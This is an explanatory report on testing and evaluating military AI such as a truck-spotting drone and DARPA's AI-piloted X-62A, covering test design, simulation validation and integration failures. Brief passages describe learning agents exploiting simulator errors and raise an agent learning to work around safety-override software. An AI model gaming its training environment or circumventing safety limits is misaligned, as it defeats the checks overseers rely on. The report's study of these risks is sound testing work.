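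Sixteen tests are not enough, because some pairs of settings have to appear more than once. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the minimum for seven factors with four settings each. A known array of 26 tests covers fifteen such factors, so 26 are enough for ten. In practice testers might fly a few dozen, because they have to work around impossible combinations, such as midsummer and deep snow, and will want to repeat some flights.

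The case for testing combinations of only a few factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that the agency's studies found no failure that needed more than six. NIST still recommends testing more than pairs, because a substantial number of faults appear only when three or more factors combine.

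For the drone, 26 flights could cover at most 3,120 of the 7,680 possible combinations of three settings, so more than half would go untested. The drone might handle snow with netting, snow at dusk and netting at dusk, yet fail when all three conditions occur together.

Programming faults also differ from weaknesses in learned models. A faulty line of code usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, so one test exposes it. A vision model might miss 10 per cent of trucks in snow at dusk, and a single flight past one truck would probably not reveal the weakness. Giving each of the 720 pairs 299 trials would take at least 4,784 flights, even if every flight covered 45 pairs. Pairwise coverage is a good way to avoid obvious gaps, but it cannot show that the drone is reliable in the conditions covered.

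### Ways of choosing the tests

Testers usually run a designed experiment when they want to know how much each factor matters. They choose an outcome, such as the share of trucks found, and set the factors at a few levels. Two heights, two kinds of light and two kinds of ground give eight combinations, which the testers fly in random order with, for example, 20 trucks in each. All 160 trucks contribute to the estimate for every factor, since 80 of them are at each height, 80 in each kind of light and 80 on each kind of ground. The results also reveal interactions between factors, such as dusk lowering the share of trucks found slightly over fields but a lot over woodland. The testers then fit a statistical model to predict performance between the conditions they tested.

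That last step is the risky one for machine learning, as the drone's possible blind spot at 150 metres showed. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, covering arrays may not be enough either.

Boundary testing concentrates on a system's limits. If a drone's maximum height is 300 metres, testers fly it at 290, 300 and 310. This works well for an engine or a wing, which usually has the most trouble near its limits, but a learned model can fail well inside them.

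In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much these shortcuts miss. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about ordinary photographs, then distorted the photographs, for example with blur, and the questions, for example with typing mistakes. Each question had 40 versions with a single distortion and 400 that combined one photograph distortion with one question distortion. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 single-distortion versions, 26 to 29 per cent failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed.

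Testing only the strongest distortions left gaps as well. Of the questions that also survived all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 11 to 14 per cent failed at some other setting. Wan and Wang then compared ways of spending 25 combined tests on each question:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
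| To cover all pairs of factors and levels | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The models were small and the photographs civilian, so the percentages do not apply to a military drone. The ranking is still informative, because failures clustered in particular combinations and the pairwise design chose tests without information about where those clusters were. The learned order required a complete record of how other models had failed, which took hundreds of thousands of queries to build. An army that keeps its failed tests from each version of a drone would accumulate a similar record.

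Testers without such a record can search for failures automatically. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance software, an algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts, glare and the truck's movements. After each simulated flight, it measures how close the drone came to failing and how likely those disturbances were, then uses both measurements to choose the next ones. Over many runs, it tends to find the more likely ways for the drone to fail. According to the guidebook, these search tools depend on a simulation that officials have already accredited.

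A search of this kind produces a list of failures and no failure rate, since it deliberately picks hard conditions. Importance sampling can recover the rate. Suppose snow at dusk makes up 1 per cent of operations, and testers give it half of 1,000 simulated flights. The drone fails on 100 of those 500 flights and on one of the 500 in other conditions. The raw failure rate is 10.1 per cent. To correct it, the testers weight each failure by how common its condition is in operations divided by how common it was in the test:

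- snow at dusk: 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02
- other conditions: 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

The estimated rate is (100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000, or about 0.4 per cent. About half of that comes from a single failure in ordinary conditions, so the estimate is uncertain. It also depends on the forecast of how often each condition will occur. If snow at dusk turns out to make up 10 per cent of operations, the same test results give a failure rate of about 2.2 per cent.

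Directed tests can find fewer faults than random ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, prove this for self-driving cars with a simple model that also fits the drone. Suppose a fault causes failure on 0.1 per cent of all flights and occurs in only one of ten types of scenario. A hundred flights sampled at random from operations have a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing it. If that scenario makes up 1 per cent of operations, splitting the flights equally among the ten types raises the chance to 65 per cent. If the scenario makes up half of operations, the equal split lowers the chance to 2 per cent, because only 10 flights test it, compared with about 50 under random sampling.

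The number of faults found can also be a misleading measure of reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of these would barely change reliability. This argument is weaker in war, because an enemy who discovers a rare fault can trigger it repeatedly.

### Narrowing the claim

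The most effective way to reduce the number of tests is to narrow the operating envelope (the approved range of conditions and missions). For the drone, the envelope might cover finding uncamouflaged army trucks on roads, from 100 to 300 metres, in daylight, without snow or fog, using a named version of the software.

Suppose that within those limits only height, cloud and roadside vegetation still make a noticeable difference, and that each has two settings. That leaves eight combinations instead of a million. If the eight are about equally common in operations, 299 failure-free trials spread evenly among them support an overall reliability of 99 per cent. Each combination gets about 37 trials, which on their own support a reliability of about 92 per cent for that combination. The same 299 trials scattered over the original million combinations would leave more than 99.9 per cent of them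 untested.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agentic command systems, which are much harder to test. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the record does not support broad claims about how these systems will behave, partly because the systems take many steps. Narrower claims about their behavior within bounded missions remain possible if the necessary methods mature.

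Narrowing the conditions a certificate covers makes it less useful. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, observe that testing needs a bounded use, while a main reason for choosing AI is that it can cope with conditions its makers didn't foresee. A drone's certificate for summer roads may be accurate, but it doesn't help a brigade heading to a winter forest. Commanders who use the drone there should treat it as untested.

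Testers also need to know which limits matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that removes one combination of conditions at a time from the training data, retrains the model and measures the change. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, type of terrain and hour of the day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither. An envelope for that model could leave out the viewing angle, at least over the range tested. The radar models discussed earlier were sensitive to angle, so testers have to work out which limits matter for each system.

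### A drone that leaves its envelope unnoticed

An envelope protects the brigade only if someone notices when the drone leaves it. Suppose the drone takes off in clear daylight, crosses a ridge and enters thin fog. It has no instrument to measure visibility. The recogniser still marks some trucks with high confidence, and the operator's screen looks normal apart from a slightly grey picture.

If the drone misses 1 per cent of trucks inside its envelope and 60 per cent outside it, and 5 per cent of trucks are on stretches where it has left the envelope, it misses about 4 per cent of all trucks. Three-quarters of those misses occur outside the envelope. The claim of 99 per cent reliability was true only inside the envelope, and the brigade experienced about 96 per cent overall.

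An automatic monitor could compare incoming images with the training data and send the drone home when they differ too much. If it catches nine in ten excursions outside the training conditions, the drone misses about 1.3 per cent of the trucks on the stretches it still covers. The monitor is now part of the reliability claim, so it needs testing too. Catching 29 excursions in a row would support a 90 per cent detection rate, but only for the kinds of excursion in the test. A monitor that recognises fog may not recognise smoke. A second monitor to check the first would have the same limitation, because there will also be conditions it was never tested in.

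Monitors are also hard to test because once one intervenes, testers can't see what would have happened otherwise, a problem Salako and Muhammad discuss for cars. If a car brakes and there is no crash, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Likewise, if the monitor turns the drone back, nobody learns whether the drone would have missed the trucks ahead. During trials, testers can let the drone fly on and record what the monitor would have done. With an armed drone, they could do this only with the weapon disabled.

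The better solution is to define as much of the envelope as possible by conditions that can be checked without the recogniser. A clock can limit flights to daylight, a map can limit them to the permitted area, and a weather report can show when to keep the drone on the ground. These checks can fail too (an enemy can jam satellite navigation, for instance), but they are unlikely to fail just because the model receives unusual images. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual tells testers to support automatic alerts and ways of returning to safer modes. If neither a weapon nor its operator can detect a dangerous exit, the approved envelope should be small enough to make that exit very unlikely.

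### Measuring whether the tests are adequate

Engineers would like a single measure of when they have tested enough. Rules for the most critical aviation software require tests to exercise every condition in the code's decisions. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue that this requirement does not suit neural networks, because tests could exercise all the code and still reveal little about how the network responds to rare inputs.

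Researchers first tried to judge the adequacy of a test set by neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that later studies found little or no correlation between the two. Some of the images that engineers generated to raise neuron coverage were also unrealistic. A newer measure, surprise adequacy, scores how much test inputs differ from the training data.

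Other measures compare two datasets. Set-difference coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines formally, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. If a winter test set contains 500 pairs of conditions and the training data lacks 100 of them, the score is 0.2. A score of zero means the training data includes every pair in the test set.

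A case from California suggests that such a score can be useful. SERC (2020), a university research centre funded by the Defense Department, describes a model that learned to detect aircraft from about 22,000 images of Southern California and did significantly worse on Northern California. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on Northern California did no worse when moved to Southern California. The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern images did of those found in the north, by 10 per cent. The comparison involves only one pair of regions, and other differences between the image sets could have contributed to the result. In separate work, retraining a model on a few images from the target setting raised accuracy more when the images were chosen to fill in missing combinations than when the same number were chosen at random.

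None of these measures is settled, and the 2024 manual leaves testers to define their own criteria. Measuring the distance between test data and operational data requires operational data, which an army may not have until it is fighting. The result also depends on which features the testers recorded. If they didn't record fog, two datasets can look identical even when one has far more of it. Most early coverage measures register only whether a combination of features appears, so one foggy image counts as much as a thousand. The link between coverage and error also varies widely between datasets.

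The aims of testing also conflict, because a test set full of surprises is good for finding weaknesses, while one that closely matches operations is good for estimating reliability. Testers need both and should keep the results separate. Zhao and colleagues add that even complete coverage does not translate into a probability of failure, so a commander cannot judge the remaining risk from a coverage score alone.

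An army can at least check whether a measure for deciding when to stop testing works for its own system. Before a trial, the testers use the measure to predict which conditions the drone has been poorly prepared for. If the drone then misses no more trucks in those conditions than in the others, they have little reason to rely on the measure.

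## When a simulation can stand in for a real test

Testing an armed drone might require 299,572 engagements. Flying them would take 41 years, but a computer could simulate them in days. Whether the simulated engagements count as evidence depends on what kinds of errors the simulation makes and what the army wants to conclude from the results.

Every simulation has errors, but it is valid for a particular claim if those errors do not change the conclusion about that claim. Suppose a simulator predicts that the truck-spotting drone will find 97 per cent of trucks on summer roads, and live flights show that such predictions are off by at most 4 percentage points. The true figure is then at least 93 per cent. An army can therefore rely on the simulator if it needs 90 per cent, but not if it needs 95 per cent.

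Whether a simulator is good enough also depends on the type of claim being tested. One with crude graphics may be good enough to check that the drone turns back at the edge of its permitted area, because the navigation software does not use the images. A photorealistic simulator is useless for testing the recogniser in fog if it simulates fog inaccurately. If a simulator inflates every model's score by ten points, the scores are wrong but the models are still ranked correctly.

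### Fidelity, validation and accreditation

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the thing it represents. Validating a simulation means gathering evidence that the resemblance is close enough for a given use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for that use. A contractor can raise fidelity by buying better graphics, but validation requires comparing the simulation with the real world.

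*DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the US rules for simulations that replace live data in operational and live-fire tests. For operational tests, the service's test organisation accredits the simulation. It must state at the outset how much uncertainty it will accept, and it may not accredit a simulation until validation is complete for the relevant part of the operating envelope. A simulation validated only for summer roads therefore cannot be accredited for snow. Programmes on DOT&E's oversight list must have a simulation accredited before any runs whose output will count as test results, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

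A simulation often combines several models, and the combination can be unsound even when each model is sound. For example, fog might thin with height in one model and be uniform in another. DOT&E guidance therefore puts more weight on showing that the whole simulation represents the real system than on validating every component.

### From pure software to live equipment

Testers can replace more and more of a simulation with real equipment and people, at rising cost.

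| Method | What it adds | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Thousands of runs a night, with full control of the conditions | Everything outside the tested software is an assumption |
| Digital twin, a model of a particular system that engineers update with data from it | The state of the actual equipment, such as a worn motor | A steady supply of data and access to the contractor's design models |
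| Hardware-in-the-loop, with the real processor or camera on a bench | Timing faults, overheating and the effects of compressing the model | A ten-minute flight usually takes ten minutes, and the laboratory has to generate convincing signals |
| Human-in-the-loop, with a real operator in a simulator | Human reactions and workload | Operators' time, and operators who know they are in no danger |
| Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing | A large battle around a few real machines | Test ranges, networks and errors where real and simulated parts meet |

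LVC testing combines real equipment (live), people in simulators (virtual) and wholly simulated forces (constructive). The army could fly one real drone over two real trucks, have a second crew fly a simulated drone from another base, and add a simulated enemy battalion. Engineers would have to insert artificial trucks into the real drone's video for the battalion to appear there. The recogniser might then find these trucks by their unnaturally sharp edges, in which case the test would overstate how well it finds real ones.

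Delays also cause errors. A simulated jet flying at 600 miles per hour will be 88 feet out of place if its position arrives a tenth of a second late. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI requires testers to track the hardware and software versions in an LVC environment. It also tells them to focus validation on how accurately the environment represents the system's performance and surroundings.

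### Why simulated performance may not carry over

Simulated sensor data is usually cleaner than real data. Real camera images suffer from motion blur, dirt on the lens and compression errors. Simulated physics leaves out effects that take a lot of computation, such as turbulence behind a ridge. Simulated scenery tends to lack the clutter that causes many false alarms, such as farm machinery, scrap metal and tarpaulins over woodpiles. A simulator can also be too harsh, so that a good drone performs worse in it than it would in real conditions.

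Simulated opponents often follow a script. A convoy scripted to stay on the road is easy to find, but a real driver who hears a drone may pull in under the trees. Passing such a test shows only that the drone can handle the scripted behavior.

Learning systems can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that chooses the actions) tries many actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn the most reward. If the simulator lets an aircraft turn more tightly than its wings would allow, and tight turns win fights, the agent will learn to depend on those turns because it can't distinguish a good tactic from a programming error.

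Suppose an agent can choose among 100 tactics, each of which would win half of real fights. The simulator's win rate for each tactic is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The tactic with the highest simulated win rate will then appear to win about 62 per cent of fights, and the agent will adopt it. Running more simulated fights does not correct this, because the error for each tactic is the same every time.

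*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that data from real aircraft is scarce, costly and often classified, so developers use simulation to train agents as well as to test them. When an agent is tested in the simulator where it learned, the test has all the same errors as the training. Testing it in a second, separately built simulator would expose some of the tactics that work only in the first.

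### Checking a simulation against live trials

Under the Department of Defense's simulation manual, testers repeat a cycle of predicting, testing live and refining. For the drone, it might go as follows:

1. Before any flights, the simulator predicts that the drone will find 92 per cent of trucks from 200 metres in light rain.
2. The testers fly in those conditions, and the drone finds 80 trucks out of 100. With that sample, the true rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, so the prediction was too high.
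3. Engineers discover that the simulator draws falling rain but no drops on the lens. They add the drops, and the simulated figure falls to 81 per cent.
4. The testers make a new prediction and fly again.

The last step is essential because the engineers adjusted the simulator to match the first flights, and the manual forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it.

The amount of live data also limits how precisely anyone can validate a simulator. If the drone's true rate is about 90 per cent, measuring it to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 trucks in that one condition. A million simulated flights can make the statistical uncertainty tiny, but they do not reduce systematic error, such as the error from the missing lens drops.

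This limit is most serious for rare failures. Suppose a simulator shows one failure in 100,000 flights but does not model a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 real flights. The real drone would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure, and the live trials would then appear to confirm the simulator.

Agreement between a simulator and live tests at a few points does not justify extrapolating to other conditions. A simulator that is right in dry weather and light rain may be wrong in snow, because snow changes the background as well as the visibility. The manual tells testers to collect live data to minimize extrapolation, and warns that a lack of live data for part of the envelope may rule out accreditation there.

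It does allow extrapolation from physical law if testers understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. Engineers who have measured a drone's drag at several speeds can estimate its range at another speed fairly well. No comparable law describes how the recogniser will respond to a snow-covered truck. Even between tested points, a small error in a simulated picture can change a learned model's answer. Retraining can also undermine validation, because a flaw in the pictures that did not affect the old model may affect the new one.

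### AI fighter pilots, from simulator to aircraft

The US programme to teach AI to fly fighters is the best-known public case of this process. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. It opened with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest between AI agents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest's purpose as finding out whether such agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres.

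Eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. In the first of three rounds, their agents flew simulated F-16s against five opponents programmed by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), according to Host (2020) in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. The agents later flew against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which used reinforcement learning to train several specialised policies for different parts of a fight and switched between them as the fight developed.

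Johns Hopkins APL reported that on 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from the contractor Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. If the fights were independent, five straight wins support only a win rate of at least about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That estimate applies only to fights against that pilot in that simulator.

The result also might not carry over to real aircraft. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also competed, noted that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. The winning agent flew straight at its opponents and fired, a difficult shot that pilots rarely attempt. The Washington Times (2024) adds that the agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Nobody dies in a simulated collision, so an agent is unlikely to learn to avoid one unless its designers penalise it. The contest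 could not show whether the head-on attack was a good tactic that people had neglected or worked only because the simulator removed the danger.

In December 2022 DARPA moved to a real jet, the X-62A VISTA. This is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew it over several days, with a safety pilot aboard to take control. The programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, so these were in effect LVC tests. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results".

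The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the agents were reprogrammed nearly every day. The Air Force could retrain them quickly in simulation between flights.

In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team tested defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the jets were little more than a second apart. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

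Officials did not disclose who won. *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) quotes Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, and did not specify whether the wins came in simulation or in the air. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Kendall flew in the AI-controlled jet in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour.

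### What the flights showed about transfer

The flights showed that agents trained largely in simulation could control a real fighter through violent manoeuvres close to another aircraft. This was an advance, because the Air Force had previously kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. The flights also showed that a team can find and correct differences between simulation and flight within months if it has a suitable test aircraft and can change the software quickly.

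The public accounts of the 21 flights do not show how well simulated results predict real ones, because they do not compare the team's predictions with the flight results. The figure of 100,000 changed lines of code does not show this either, since it combines corrections of simulation errors with new features and ordinary bug fixes. These changes also mean that the flights did not all test the same system, so they cannot support a reliability figure for the final version. The pilots never used the safety switch, which is evidence that they saw nothing alarming enough to stop a fight, but it does not show that the agents made no mistakes.

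The X-62A work also covered a narrow range of conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that it did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. The developers worked with a fixed task and a fixed set of inputs and actions, whereas in a real fight an agent may have to work out where the enemy is from a faint, intermittent signal.

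Later tests have filled some of these gaps. In September 2024, engineers flight-tested software on the X-62A to override commands that would breach safety limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying rather than an AI agent, so the tests don't show how well the software would restrain an agent that had learned to work around it.

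In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights. The article also cites Lockheed Martin's statement that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. The intercepts are direct evidence that an agent can act on a real sensor's output, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

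By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use several such aircraft to test groups of agents in combat beyond visual range, where sensors and uncertainty matter much more than in a dogfight. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it. American testers lack a settled procedure for testing these agents, because the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI excludes reinforcement learning.

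### Digital tools in other weapon programmes

Few weapon programmes have access to models and software comparable to the X-62A team's. In its December 2025 report on weapon testing, GAO-26-107009, GAO examined the use of digital twins and digital threads (linked records that follow a system's data from design to use). The Pentagon's policy on developmental testing required testers to consider digital twins for only some software programmes. None of the eight weapon programmes GAO reviewed had plans that considered using twins or threads for repeated rounds of testing.

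One obstacle was access to the digital models, which contractors usually build. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiating for models and data had sometimes taken an extra year. The acquisition strategy for the T-7A training jet did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. Under the simulation manual, test organisations are to seek such access through contracts, but this works only if programmes consult them early. Officials at nearly half the programmes said they had not sought testers' input when drafting their acquisition strategies.

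Testers also depend on the programmes for money to buy digital tools. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found no common standards for representing systems and environments digitally. GAO did find working examples at the Army's test command, which has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. These models let it run many more tests than it could on the ground and simulate weather that the range does not have that day. The command has also run a test that combined live and virtual equipment across the country.

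GAO made 13 recommendations, including that test policies require digital twins and threads. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit mainly compared the Pentagon's test policies with how leading companies develop products. Testers cannot check a contractor's model unless they can obtain it, although requiring more digital tools will not make the tools' predictions valid.

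### Rare and dangerous conditions

Some tests are too dangerous to carry out in the real world, such as flying an armed drone over a crowded market to learn what it does when its radio link fails. Others require conditions that are too rare or too large to arrange, such as an attack by hundreds of missiles. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI therefore requires test strategies to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Supporters of simulation can also fairly argue that the alternative is often no test at all, which would leave officials guessing.

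The objection is that testers know least about the simulator's errors in these conditions, because the danger or rarity that prevents a live test also prevents them from collecting live data for validation. A simulator that is excellent on clear summer roads, where the army hardly needs it, might still be wrong about a burning town. A precise result from such a simulator could also do harm if an official relied on it to approve a use they would have rejected based on guesswork.

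The objection has less force when testers can make the danger artificial while keeping the relevant behaviour real. For example, they can test collision avoidance by flying a real aircraft towards a simulated one in empty sky. This works if the real aircraft receives the simulated aircraft's position as data, but if it has to spot the simulated aircraft with a camera, the test again depends on artificial images. Testers can also validate parts of a dangerous scenario separately, for instance by photographing vehicles through smoke on a range, but they would still have to show that the parts behave the same way together.

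Failures in simulation are generally more useful than successes. If the simulated drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck in smoke, testers can stage that scene with a parked ambulance, a smoke generator and a real drone without a warhead. If the real drone makes the same mistake, they have found a real fault. A million simulated flights through smoke without a mistake give the army little reason to add smoke to the operating envelope if nobody has compared the simulated smoke with real smoke.

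## What appears only when AI is joined to real equipment

Integration testing checks whether parts that work on their own still work together. In the truck-spotting drone, these parts include the recogniser, camera, processor, autopilot and radio, and the brigade's command system at the other end of the link. The Pentagon's AI office issued guidance in 2024 that treats systems integration as a separate part of testing AI. This makes sense because a model can fail inside a machine even though its training has not changed.

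### How a good model fails inside a machine

One cause is compression. Engineers usually train a model on large processors, which store each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number. To fit the model on a drone's chip, they may round the parameters to 8 bits, which leaves only 256 possible values for each. The drone will probably still find a large, clear truck, but the model's confidence in a small, distant one might drop from 81 to 79 per cent. If the reporting threshold is 80 per cent, the drone stops marking that truck.

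A hard landing can also twist the camera mount. The drone calculates a truck's position from the camera's angle, so a one-degree twist misplaces a truck a kilometre away by about 17 metres. Vibration blurs the picture. Processors slow down when they overheat, and a model that takes 0.15 seconds per image in a cool laboratory might take 0.45 seconds in a drone that has been sitting in the sun.

Other failures occur between two programs that each meet their specifications. One program may send height above sea level to another that expects height above the ground. Makers also choose different responses to a lost radio link, so one drone may hover while another flies home. Many safety functions, such as the lock on weapon release, are in conventional software that another company wrote, and the recogniser's test scores don't measure them.

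Testers can find some of these faults on a bench by connecting one part at a time. They replay recorded footage through the drone's actual chip, compare the results with the original model's, then add the camera, the autopilot and the radio. If a fault appears, they check the newest connection first.

Testing gets harder when several autonomous systems work together. Ten kinds of drone and boat form 45 possible pairs, and an update to any one kind means testing nine pairs again. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* how systems from different programmes will work together as the military removes much of the operator's role.

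### How a small delay can change the target

Military systems already pass detections along several links. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a company press release, describes a sonar that detected an underwater vehicle and passed the track through two Anduril products and the Navy's command system to an operator, who saw it on a screen seconds later. Engineers designing such a chain give each step a time allowance, and these allowances add up to the time budget.

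The numbers in this example are illustrative. The unarmed drone finds an army truck and sends its position through headquarters to an armed drone, which turns its camera to the expected position and locks on to the nearest vehicle. The truck is moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with an ambulance 40 metres behind it at the same speed. The engineers have allowed two seconds for these steps, so the armed drone points its camera 30 metres ahead of the reported position.

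| Step | Budget (seconds) | This flight (seconds) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera delivers an image | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Recogniser marks the truck | 0.15 | 0.45 | Hot processor |
| Software calculates a map position | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Radio sends it to headquarters | 0.30 | 0.90 | Weak signal, so the radio repeats the message |
| Command system updates its map and forwards the position | 0.40 | 1.00 | The report just missed the previous update |
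| Radio sends it to the armed drone | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Armed drone turns its camera | 0.70 | 0.70 | |
| Total | 2.00 | 3.50 | |

In the extra 1.5 seconds, the truck travels 22.5 metres past the aiming point. The ambulance is 17.5 metres short of that point, closer than the truck, so the armed drone locks on to the ambulance. The recogniser identified the truck correctly and every message arrived intact.

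The wrong vehicle becomes the nearest once the extra delay exceeds 1.33 seconds. No two of the three delays add up to that much, so tests that introduced them one or two at a time would not have exposed the problem. Testers could find it by adding artificial delay until the armed drone picks the wrong vehicle, which would also show how much extra delay the design can tolerate.

The usual remedy is to stamp each position with the time the camera took the image. The armed drone can then calculate that the report is 3.5 seconds old and aim 52.5 metres ahead. This works only if the two drones' clocks agree and the stamp records the right moment. A stamp added when the radio first sends the message would leave out 0.6 seconds of the delay. The truck may also have braked since the image was taken, so the armed drone should reject positions older than some limit and check again that the vehicle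 in view is an army truck.

### Boats and aircraft that failed in trials

Several trials in 2025 and 2026 went wrong at the connections between systems or in software outside the AI. Most of the public evidence comes from leaks and the manufacturers.

In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews were towing them ashore until 9 a.m. the next day. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that excerpts a Wall Street Journal investigation, quotes four sailors who warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

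On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary investigation attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

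A drone boat stalled in July during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) calls it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

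Reuters attributes the June and July accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

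Aircraft have failed in other ways. In January 2025 a Ghost X, Anduril's small helicopter drone, spun out of control during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it says it has fixed. In November 2025 an Air Force plane over Florida released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone, which nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in another test soon after. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which draws on an Air Force test summary, gives no cause for the Altius crashes.

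The clearest official explanation concerns the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026 and was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that it is separate from the "AI pilot" software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for the programme. Tests of the AI pilot alone would therefore not have revealed the fault, even if it had scored perfectly.

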